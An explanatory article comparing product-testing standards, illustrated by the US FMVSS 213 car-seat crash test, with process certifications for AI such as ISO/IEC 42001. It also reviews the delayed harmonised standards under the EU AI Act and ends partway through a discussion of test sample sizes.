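# Standards for assessing whether AI products are safe and fit for purpose

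## What it takes to show that a product is safe and fit for purpose

Standards are published documents that set out an agreed way of making, measuring or managing something. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) products can follow standards for organising their work, managing risk, keeping records and handing a product over to a customer. Far fewer standards explain how to test whether the finished product is safe and does its job, what result is good enough, and how to document the findings. Older industries have both kinds of standard, and child car seats illustrate the difference.

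### Standards and where they get their force

The usual definition of a standard comes from a guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013), part of the IEC's online dictionary, repeats that a standard is a document that rests on consensus, has the approval of a recognised body, and provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results". A standard can therefore cover how a company designs and checks its products, or it can cover the products themselves. The difference matters a good deal for AI, because a company can fully meet the first kind of standard and still give a buyer no information about the product itself.

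Committees of experts draft standards, and national standards bodies vote on them. For information technology, ISO/IEC (1994) required approval by 75% of the national bodies that cast a vote before a standard could be published. Under ISO/IEC's working rules, consensus also requires the drafters to resolve substantial objections. A joint ISO/IEC subcommittee, SC 42, handles AI.

Nobody has to follow a voluntary standard, but it gains force when someone with power over the maker refers to it. A buyer can write it into a contract. A legislature can attach a legal benefit to following it, as the European Union does. A regulator can also incorporate it into a binding rule by reference. For example, the American rule for child car seats incorporates a method for measuring the stiffness of foam from ASTM, a private standards organisation, which makes that method part of federal law. The rule itself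 is also called a "standard", although a government agency issued it and makers must follow it. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from Croatia's standards body, uses "normative document" as the general term for all such documents, including regulations.

The documents in this family do different jobs, and a maker usually needs several of them at once.

| Kind of document | What it fixes | Car-seat example |
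|---|---|---|
| Process standard | How an organisation develops, manages or hands over products | ISO 9001, on quality management |
| Product requirement | A property the product must have | New harness webbing must hold at least 11,000 newtons |
| Test-method standard | How to measure and report one property, with no pass mark | ASTM's method for foam stiffness |
| Conformity-assessment rule | Who checks a product or organisation against the requirements, and how | The maker declares conformity on the label |

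An assessment standard combines these pieces for one type of product. It specifies how to test whether the product is safe and fit for purpose, how to judge the result and how to write it up.

### A car seat on a sled

The United States regulates car seats through Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 213. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration updated the standard's frontal-crash test in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023). The new version, FMVSS 213b, applies to every seat made on or after December 5, 2026.

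The child seat is tested on a sled-mounted bench that imitates the rear seat of a car, with cushions, belts and anchor points of fixed design. A technician installs the seat according to the maker's instructions, tightens the belt holding it to the bench to a tension of 53.5 to 67 newtons, and straps in a crash-test dummy at 9 to 18 newtons. The laboratory has to stay between 20.6 and 22.2 °C for most of the child dummies. The sled then simulates a head-on crash with a velocity change of 48 km/h and an acceleration that stays within a prescribed curve. NHTSA chooses among several permitted ways of attaching the seat, and the seat has to pass with any of them, so a maker cannot tune the product to one favourable installation.

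Then come the acceptance criteria, which are the results a product must reach, fixed before anyone runs the test. The best known is the head injury criterion (HIC), which may not exceed 1,000. An engineer records the acceleration $a$ of the dummy's head, in multiples of gravity, and looks for the interval from $t_1$ to $t_2$, at most 36 milliseconds long, that gives the largest value of

$$\mathrm{HIC} = (t_2 - t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2 - t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a\,dt\right]^{2.5}$$

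The exponent makes spikes in acceleration count for much more than gentle pushes. A steady 60 g held for the full 36 milliseconds scores about 1,004, which just fails. Chest acceleration may not exceed 60 g, except for periods totaling no more than 3 milliseconds. In a typical forward-facing seat, the head may travel up to 720 mm forward of a reference point on the bench if a tether strap holds the top of the seat, or 813 mm without one. The knees may travel up to 915 mm. No load-bearing part may break off.

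What comes out is a report on a particular product. James (2019), in *Safety Compliance Testing for FMVSS 213 Child Restraint Systems*, gave NHTSA 161 pages on one model, the Britax Marathon ClickTight. James's employer, MGA Research Corporation, crashed six of these seats on the earlier version of the bench, against the same limits. Four of the runs produced head and chest scores:

| Dummy and direction | HIC (limit 1,000) | Chest, g (limit 60) | Head travel, mm (limit 720) | Knee travel, mm (limit 915) |
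|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month-old, rear-facing | 366 | 55 | n/a | n/a |
| 12-month-old, forward-facing | 184 | 47 | 575 | 579 |
| 3-year-old, forward-facing | 328 | 47 | 625 | 692 |
| 6-year-old, forward-facing | 400 | 54 | 556 | 805 |

All six seats passed, and the report shows by how much. The chest score for the rear-facing infant came much closer to its limit than any head score did. The report also includes the month of manufacture, sled-run numbers, calibration records and photographs, and notes that the word "in" was missing from a required sentence on the label.

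The current edition of NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS No. 213 Child Restraint Systems* (2023) requires laboratories to calibrate their instruments at least once a year, recalibrate a dummy after 30 tests or six months, and film each frontal crash at 1,000 frames per second or more. A test that departs from the procedure in any way is invalid, and the laboratory must telephone the agency about it within 24 hours.

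Still, NHTSA acknowledges some of the limits of this evidence. Its contractors may test under slightly milder conditions than the standard allows, to leave room for measurement tolerances, and their reports may not cover every requirement. The agency therefore believes that a maker probably needs more than such a report to certify a seat.

According to *Test procedures*, a web page on car-seat testing, a designer can usually get a better head-injury score by letting the head move further forward. But the most common head injury in real crashes happens when the child's head strikes something in the car, so this change can make the injury more likely. Test designers would call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. The separate limit on how far the head can move partly addresses this problem.

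By comparison, SCHROTH Safety Products' *Certificate* (2024) states that an audit found the company, a German maker of restraints for aircraft and ground vehicles, in line with ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. It covers everything from development to distribution and is valid until February 2027, but it doesn't specify any load, test dummy or limit. Intertek's *Certificate of Registration* (2023), for the Danish company BIBS, covers the "development, production and sales" of baby and toddler products, presumably including products that BIBS had not yet designed at the time of the audit.

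The certificate is still useful. Crash-testing six seats gives little assurance about the ten-thousandth if it leaves the factory with a different buckle, and a working quality system keeps later seats like the ones tested. But the certificate is evidence about the company. It doesn't show what happens to a three-year-old's head at 48 km/h, which requires other evidence.

### Verification, validation and purpose

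Engineers check a product through verification and validation. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for an AI testing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its wording for both from ISO 9000, the vocabulary of quality management. Verification ensures that "design and development outputs meet the input requirements", meaning the specification the builders worked to. Validation ensures that products meet "the requirements for the specified application or intended use". For a child car seat, verification includes pulling on a harness strap to see whether it holds 11,000 newtons, while validation means checking whether the seat protects a child in a family's car. NIST points out that validation requires knowing the use, the context and the user's needs. In the same scheme, testing means strictly specified, repeatable measurement. It is one method of evaluation,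 and interviewing users is another.

A product can pass verification and fail validation if the specification was wrong. The sled test verifies a car seat against the federal limits, but it helps validate the seat only to the extent that the test bench, dummy and crash resemble real ones. That resemblance declines as cars change. NHTSA redesigned the bench because rear seats had changed, and it made the lap-and-shoulder belt the main way of attaching most car seats because nearly all cars now have one. These changes concern external validity, the degree to which test results hold in real use. A related concern is whether the tests cover enough kinds of crash. *Updated federal car seat safety requirements go into effect* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the rules that took effect in December 2026 also added a side-impact test. Before then, a seat could meet every federal requirement without being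 tested in a side impact.

Calling a product "safe" is incomplete without saying for whom, for what use and in which conditions. The intended purpose of a product is the use, users and conditions that its provider specifies. For car seats, the intended purpose determines the test. A seat recommended for children between 13.6 and 18.2 kg is tested with a dummy representing a three-year-old, and a wider weight range requires additional dummies. The same seat can be suitable for a baby when it faces backward but dangerous when it faces forward, because a baby's neck cannot withstand the pull of the head in a frontal crash. NHTSA therefore forbids makers to recommend the forward-facing position for children under 12 kg. Booster seats must carry a statement that they are not certified for use in aircraft.

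Safety in this sense also allows some risk. For example, a chest acceleration of 59 g passes, even though it would still hurt a person. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place, and an acceptance criterion is in effect a decision about how much of it to tolerate.

To be fit for purpose, a product similarly has to achieve its intended purpose in the conditions where people will use it. In medicine, efficacy means that a product delivers its benefit under test conditions, and effectiveness means that it does so in ordinary use. A trained technician sets the belt tension on the sled with a gauge, while a tired parent in a car park does it by feel. The scores in James's report are therefore evidence of efficacy, and only injury records from real crashes could establish effectiveness.

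### Who may assess

Under American law, the maker first certifies the seat and prints the declaration on its label. Makers know their product best, but they also have the most to gain from a pass. Some test well beyond what the rules require. Graco, a large manufacturer, told ABC News that it also runs rear-impact and rollover tests and tests at extreme interior temperatures. The regulator, NHTSA, then has contracted laboratories test production seats, as it did with the Britax model.

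A buyer may also assess the product. NIST gives the example of an organisation that validates an AI system against its own business needs before procuring it. A buyer knows how the product will be used but seldom knows how it works inside, while a developer often knows how it works but not how it will be used. A third party, such as a test laboratory or a certification company like Intertek, can also do the assessment. Where accreditation exists, it means that another body has checked the assessor's competence. Using an independent assessor removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the assessor still needs an agreed test and an agreed limit. Without them, even an accredited laboratory can only report the results of whatever it happened to try.

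### What AI does to this scheme

A car seat is relatively easy to test because people designed every part of it, a crash can put force on it in only a limited number of ways, and it stays the same after it is sold. AI products tend to lack all of these advantages.

AI products learn their behaviour in training. Developers choose the data and the training method, but evaluators have no design to check part by part. A laboratory testing a car seat can pull the webbing, work the buckle and burn the padding separately before it crash-tests the whole seat. NIST considers it difficult to break many AI systems into parts this way. It also considers formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, generally out of reach for large models. Evaluators' results are often tendencies and likelihoods, which makes it harder to define a pass.

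The inputs to AI products are also open-ended. Six sled runs cover the main ways of using a car seat tolerably well, but nobody can list everything people will type into a chatbot. There are far more situations worth testing than a finite budget can cover, and the intended purpose becomes a less reliable guide to actual use. Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026) note in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* that the EU's AI Act treated general chatbots as a typical limited-risk product, but therapy then turned out to be one of their top uses. They also cite a warning from a 2025 summit report in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI tools capable of so many tasks "seriously challenge the traditional intended use framework" for medical devices. If the provider's stated purpose no longer predicts how people use a product, testers can't rely on it to decide what to test.

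AI products also change after release. Some systems keep learning, developers replace the model behind a product without changing its name, and the conditions of use can change even when the software does not. All evaluation results become outdated, but NIST considers the problem particularly pronounced for AI. A year-old report on a chatbot may describe a version that customers can no longer use, whereas a report on a seat built in October 2018 still describes that seat.

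These difficulties do not show that assessment is impossible, but its absence is a problem for buyers now. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, compares the market to a car showroom where the dealer answers every question about safety with a certificate and never with a number. Existing metrics usually describe low-level abilities of the underlying model, not the whole product. ITU adds that procurement departments cannot write clear quality measures into their tenders, and engineers building a system in-house do not know when it is good enough to release.

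An AI company can obtain a certificate for how it works, but will often find no agreed test for what it sells. This general claim may well be wrong for particular products, since regulators of medical devices and cars were testing products long before AI arrived. A reader can check it for a given AI product by looking for a published document that specifies the set-up, the load, the pass limit and the report, as in the car seat example.

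## ISO/IEC 42001 and the standards for how AI is built and handed over

The best-known certificate an AI company can get is for ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products involving AI. It requires an "AI management system", a set of policies, objectives and procedures for AI work. Its clauses follow the same structure as other management standards such as ISO 9001, so a company can build on a quality system it already has.

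### From policy to internal audit

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that examines photographs of scaffolding and flags loose joints. To conform to ISO/IEC 42001, it first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It identifies what the tool is for, who has a stake in it (builders, site inspectors, insurers) and what they require, and decides which of those requirements the management system will address. Senior managers then adopt an AI policy, which must commit the company to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement, and assign responsibility for carrying it out.

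Next, the company sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. According to *What are the ISO 42001 requirements*, an explainer from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, this involves identifying the organisation's "appetite for risk". ISO/IEC refers to other guidance documents here but gives no figures. The scaffolding company might decide that its tool may miss one loose joint in 1,000, while a competitor accepts one in 20. Both could conform, provided that no law or contract sets a stricter limit. An auditor who thought one in 20 was reckless could not cite a stricter figure from the standard.

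The company then assesses its risks by working out what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad the consequences would be for itself, individuals and society. It compares the results with its own criteria. Its method must be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. That helps the company compare this year's tool with last year's, but it doesn't make the figures comparable with a competitor's. In a separate impact assessment, the company considers how deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse would affect people outside it. For the scaffolding tool, foreseeable misuse would probably include a site manager ceasing to send a human inspector.

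To treat the risks, the company selects controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, by Mohandas's count, and not all of them are mandatory. The company compares its selection with the list, adds any controls it needs, and writes a "statement of applicability" to justify what it included and left out. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

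One control in the annex, on verification and validation, is the closest that ISO/IEC 42001 comes to product testing. Cyberday's *A.6.2.4*, a compliance vendor's guide, paraphrases the control as requiring the organisation to document its procedures and specify how and when it will apply them. A scaffolding company with no test plan would therefore have a problem at its audit, but a weak plan might be accepted, because the company chooses the photographs, the measure and the pass limit.

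Finally, the company checks itself. Tech Jacks Solutions, another vendor, explains that internal auditors compare practice with the standard and the company's own rules at planned intervals. Managers review the results. When something has gone wrong, the company has to remove the cause so that it doesn't happen again. ISO/IEC 42001 defines "effectiveness" as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. This is much weaker than effectiveness in medicine, since the company is measured against its own plan.

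### What the auditor examines

An outside certification body can audit all this and issue a certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets the rules for such bodies, which mostly concern auditors' competence and independence. An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. The team as a whole must know every control in the annex to ISO/IEC 42001 and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. A certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI or carry out their internal audits, and it may not outsource the work.

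The auditors look at records, which can include evidence of how well the controls work and even source code and raw data. If a client asks to withhold confidential material, the certification body decides whether it can do an adequate audit without it. If it can't, the audit cannot go ahead. A competent team could learn a lot about a company this way, but it is still auditing the management system. The auditors might read the scaffolding company's test report to see whether the company followed its own procedure. The competence rules don't require them to photograph some loose joints and run the tool themselves.

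ISO/IEC states this limit openly. Every certificate must state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". Certification bodies must also have liability cover in case a client breaches its organisational obligations, and a note specifies that "This is not product liability."

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced in November 2024 that it had obtained an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It covers four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to large AI models; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. The certificate means that an outside auditor checked how AWS assesses risks, assigns responsibility and follows up on failures for these services, and found that its management system meets the standard. A certificate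 of this type does not certify that Transcribe reaches any particular level of accuracy, whatever the accent or background noise, so a buyer could not use it to tell whether Transcribe works better than a certified rival.

### Validation and handover in ISO/IEC 5338

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the engineering to other documents. One is ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), which covers an AI system from the first idea to its retirement. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024). ISO/IEC 5338 adapts two older systems and software engineering standards to AI, adding processes for acquiring knowledge, preparing data and continuous validation. A developer conforms by carrying out every process or documenting why any omitted process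 is irrelevant.

For a machine-learning model, the developer first sets requirements, acquires and prepares data, and trains the model. Verification then tests the model before deployment. In the handover, called transition, the developer puts the system into use in its real setting. Validation, a process inherited from the older standards, collects evidence that the system meets its users' needs there. Continuous validation repeats the testing after deployment.

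In the scaffolding example, verification could mean counting the joints the tool misses in photographs that the developer kept out of training. Transition would mean putting the tool on inspectors' phones and showing them how to use it. Validation would test whether it helps them on a wet building site, with dirty lenses and poor light. Continuous validation would check for data drift, such as a new type of clamp absent from the training photographs, and for concept drift, which could happen if new safety rules reclassified some sound joints as loose.

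This is a sensible order of work, and a developer who skips a step risks problems. But ISO/IEC doesn't set pass limits for any of the stages. Developers can set conditions for starting and finishing a stage, based on what their own system needs. The supplier has to deliver a product that meets the requirements in its agreement with the customer, so the agreement is supposed to contain the missing limits. In negotiating it, the supplier should consider a trial before deployment, the supply of data, monitoring during use, and what to do if performance falls short. A large construction firm may be able to negotiate a limit and perhaps test for it, but a small builder with a monthly subscription will probably accept whatever terms the supplier offers.

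The omission is reasonable because the same standard has to cover both a spam filter and a system that inspects scaffolding, and no single error rate would suit both. ISO/IEC also acknowledges that formal tests of a model's correctness have inherent limitations, and that even agreeing on when to accept a dataset is "very difficult to formalize". Specific limits would have to come from standards for narrower types of product.

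### What the committee has finished

By July 2026, SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee, had published 44 documents and had 48 in development, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Both totals include full standards as well as other documents, such as technical reports.

| Subject | Published | In development |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and concepts | Vocabulary (22989); framework for machine learning (23053) | Amendments on generative AI |
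| Data | Data life cycle (8183); data quality, in six parts (5259) | Removing personal identifiers from training data (25569) |
| Management | Management system (42001); impact assessment (42005); certification bodies (42006) | Guidance on implementing 42001 (42003) |
| Performance measurement | Classification (4213); quality evaluation (25058); robustness of neural networks (24029, Parts 1 and 2) | New versions of 4213 and 25058; language systems (23282); reliability (25570) |
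| Testing | Overview (42119, Part 2) | 42119, Parts 3, 7 and 8 |
| Conformity schemes for AI systems | None | Framework for designing them (42007) |

A project list that ISO published a month earlier listed 43 published documents and 49 in development. By a rough count based on titles, six of the published documents and twelve of those in development are mainly about measuring, evaluating or testing AI systems. Three of the six published ones are already due for revision. The committee is clearly working on the gap, but it started with vocabulary and management. Its European counterpart likewise finished a quality-management standard, EN 18286, before most of its other work for the EU's AI Act.

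ISO/IEC 4213 sets out test methods for classification, the task of sorting inputs into categories. The guidance on quality evaluation, ISO/IEC (2024), lists characteristics such as security, user satisfaction and freedom from risk. A buyer can use it to write acceptance criteria into a contract, but has to supply the figures for those criteria.

### The ISO/IEC 42119 testing series

The most relevant project is ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. ISO's June list contains Parts 2, 3, 7 and 8, of which only Part 2 is finished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) is an overview of just over 30 pages that applies ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an existing series on software testing, to AI. Testers choose tests based on the system's risks. The document covers the test process, documentation, and levels and types of test, including special ones for data quality and AI models.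 It also describes coverage measures, which indicate how much of a system the tests have exercised, and gives an example of a risk assessment. It should help the scaffolding company design a much better test plan. But each company chooses tests based on its own reading of the risks, so two competitors could both follow Part 2 and produce results that buyers can't compare.

Part 3 covers verification and validation by formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and it has progressed slowly. ISO/IEC registered a project with the same scope under a different number in November 2022. The first final draft went back to the committee in October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). A second followed in February 2026, and the June list still showed it as awaiting approval.

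ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, which dates from April 2025, will give guidance on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as an early work item on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, in late August 2026.

Part 8 covers systems that generate text from a text prompt, including chatbots. A working group has prepared a draft, according to ISO/IEC's *Part 8*, but the project is formally at an early stage. The original proposal, published by the British Standards Institution (BSI) as *Part 8*, describes current methods for assessing such systems as fragmented and reports that developers want more consistency. It also rules out "specific quantitative technical details", such as a minimum number of prompts.

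That number matters a great deal. Suppose that testers draw prompts at random from normal use and see no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate of roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Two testers could both report that they found no problems, one after 50 prompts and the other after 50,000, but the harmful rate could plausibly be as high as 6% in the first case and about 0.006% in the second. Red teaming doesn't draw prompts at random, so the formula behind these limits doesn't apply to it directly, but its results also depend on how hard the testers tried. The draft may change, and NIST's proposed testing standard could become another contribution to ISO/IEC's work.

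### What a certified process proves

The limits of process certification have already harmed patients in the medical-device industry. For years, the French breast-implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the facts in *Schmitt* (2017), a case that began with a German patient's claim for damages. TÜV Rheinland made eight audit visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants.

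PIP's founder told police he had instructed staff to hide the evidence from the auditors. Reports of unusually frequent ruptures led French inspectors to uncover the fraud in March 2010. By then, roughly 300,000 women around the world had the implants. In Britain, an expert group led by Bruce Keogh, medical director of the National Health Service in England, concluded in 2012 that PIP implants ruptured at least twice as often as others, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

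The court held that a certification body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices, and had to act only when there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A Paris appeal court nonetheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. European law now requires certification bodies to audit medical-device makers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

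PIP is an extreme case. A company willing to lie to auditors could also send a test laboratory a few good implants, so product testing would have caught PIP only if someone had taken implants from the production line or the market. Still, the case shows that a company can hold a valid certificate for years while selling an unsafe product, and that a certificate's reliability depends on how much auditors can see of what the company really does.

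The best evidence about ordinary, honest companies comes from research on ISO 9001 and related standards, which have existed for decades. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with matched companies that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000. Adopters were far more likely to survive, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and pay than surviving non-adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

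Companies may benefit from certification without getting better at what they do. *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) followed American factories over 11 years and found that certified ones grew faster after certification, but that operational improvements did not account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about their suppliers, which suggests that much of the benefit came from what the certificate signalled to buyers. Well-run companies may also be more likely to seek certification, and matching certified companies with similar uncertified ones can't fully correct for this. Neither study measured whether products became safer, which is what a buyer of AI would want to know, and ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have a comparable record.

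Defenders of process standards still have a good case. A process standard applies to every product a company makes, including products for which nobody will ever write a test. It also addresses the causes of failure. A test can show that the scaffolding tool misses rusty joints, but someone then has to find out that the training photographs came from new building sites, collect better ones and make sure the next version doesn't repeat the mistake. A working management system also covers the next release, which an old test report does not.

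These arguments support having process standards, but a certificate doesn't replace testing, because a company can follow excellent procedures faithfully and still use a pass limit that is far too lax. ISO/IEC provides for combining the two. A product-certification scheme can reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to spare the maker duplicate checks, then award the product its own mark of conformity. To award that mark, the scheme would need requirements for the product itself.

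## The European Union's missing standards for high-risk AI

The European Union has tried to create requirements for AI products themselves. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates certain AI systems much as European law regulates lifts and medical devices. The provider has to show that a system meets legal requirements before selling it, and technical standards explain how to meet those requirements. Most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026. By then, legislators had postponed the main duties, partly because the standards were late.

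### How the Act depends on standards

The strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs outside assessment under a law listed in the Act's Annex I. It is usually also high-risk if it is used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control.

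Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Hiring appears in Annex III, so the company has to manage the software's risks, use suitable training data, keep records, inform its customers and make human oversight possible. The software must also reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9 requires the company to test it before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The law therefore requires acceptance criteria, as the American car-seat rule does, but the thresholds only have to suit the software's intended purpose.

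European legislators left out the figures on purpose. Since 1985, they have generally written only "essential requirements" into product laws and left the technical details to standards. The Commission, the EU's executive, asks recognised standards bodies to write these standards. For AI, the bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The Commission then checks each one against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

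A standard written at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard, and the citation gives it legal force. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which would have to show that the product does not conform. Before the citation, a standard has no special status. Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards bodies could in theory adopt one that is "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong".

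Companies may ignore harmonised standards, but then they have to work out for themselves how to show that they comply. The presumption of conformity therefore helps the hiring company. How much it helps a job applicant depends on whether the standard requires the software to reach a certain result or only requires the company to choose a threshold and record its reasons.

### Who checks the systems

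The company selling the hiring software may assess it under a procedure called internal control, with no outside review required before the software goes on sale. The company checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the software match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The same procedure applies to seven of the eight areas in Annex III.

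The eighth area is biometrics, which includes face recognition. Providers of these systems can choose internal control, a form of self-assessment, only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitutes issued by the Commission, to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an assessor approved by a national authority. Until the missing standards or substitutes for them are available, biometrics companies cannot use internal control.

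Makers of regulated products that contain AI follow the assessment procedure in the law on that product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, clarifies that this doesn't always require a notified body. If the product law lets makers rely on harmonised standards instead, they can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI.

Self-assessment can be strict when it rests on published limits that the regulator can retest against, as it does for American car seats. A European authority that wanted to retest the hiring software would first have to decide what counts as a pass.

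### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

The Commission made its request in May 2023, before the Act was final. The request covered ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to deliver. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, they missed that deadline. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too.

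*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, reports that disputes over new projects and their scope tested "the limits of decision-making processes" in the committees. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and the Commission later said the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

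In October 2025, the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts before the wider working groups considered them. A draft that passed its first vote, at the public enquiry stage, could also be published without the usual second vote. Skipping the second vote saves months, but national bodies can no longer reject a text after seeing how the drafters dealt with their comments.

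In the amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, legislators then moved the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union said this was partly because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude, for example, AI intended solely for convenience or to optimise performance.

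Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. Raposo's main objection is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline doesn't change. People who want strict rules also have reason to be unhappy, because until December 2027 the hiring company has no duty under the Act to test its software against any threshold, although laws against discrimination still apply. Companies also have less extra time than the new deadline suggests, since a standard published in November 2027 would be little help to a company that had to design its product and collect its test data a year earlier.

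### What the committee has delivered

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal has cited it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the publication of Implementing Decision 2026/2274. It was still the only harmonised standard for the Act when the European Parliament updated its timeline a week later.

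EN 18286 covers how a provider organises and documents its work and controls a system over its life cycle. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission had considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for this, but found its concept of risk and its overall objective too different from the Act's. EN 18286 settles a large part of providers' paperwork, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* goes further and claims that it "changes everything". Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is a process standard, so following it doesn't show how well the hiring software works.

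The remaining work is divided among several drafts, which carry the prefix "prEN" until they become European standards.

| Subject | Document | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development; draft circulated for comment in May |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
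| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Data quality and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

Catalogues give conflicting information about the two parts of prEN 18229, but the risk-management draft confirms that Part 1 is titled "Logging, transparency and human oversight". Part 2 covers accuracy and robustness. It is the most important document for product testing because it deals with how well a system works and how well it copes with errors and unexpected inputs. The conformity-assessment draft, prEN 18285, is meant to set out how to check a system against the Act, and is also unfinished.

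Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It pointed developers to a Code of Practice, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity.

### The risk-management draft, clause by clause

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18228, is the unfinished document that best shows how the committee intends to handle acceptance criteria. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly excludes risks to the company. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

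**Clause 4** requires managers to have a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The company must set criteria for each residual risk and for all of them together. For example, the hiring company might allow the software's rejection rates for equally qualified men and women to differ by at most three percentage points. The company must also write a risk management plan and keep its records in a risk management file.

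Clause 5 links risk management to the stages of the system's life. In clause 6, the provider starts from the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identifies hazards and how they could lead to harm. Misuse might include an employer using hiring software to reject applicants automatically when the provider meant it only to rank them for a human reader. The provider then estimates each risk and, in clause 7, compares the estimates with its criteria.

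**Clause 8**, which takes up about three of the draft's 70 pages, covers testing. The company writes a test plan, which the draft says describes the test objectives and "the means and schedule for achieving them", and it monitors the tests and reports on them. The clause also covers testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary tests outside a laboratory or simulation, in the setting where customers will use the system. For the hiring software, this could mean a trial at an employer with real applicants, who might have to give informed consent. Such a trial would provide evidence of external validity that old application files cannot.

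The size of a test decides whether it can answer the question at all. If the software rejects about half of all applicants, and the company tests it on $n$ equally qualified men and $n$ equally qualified women, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their rejection rates is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

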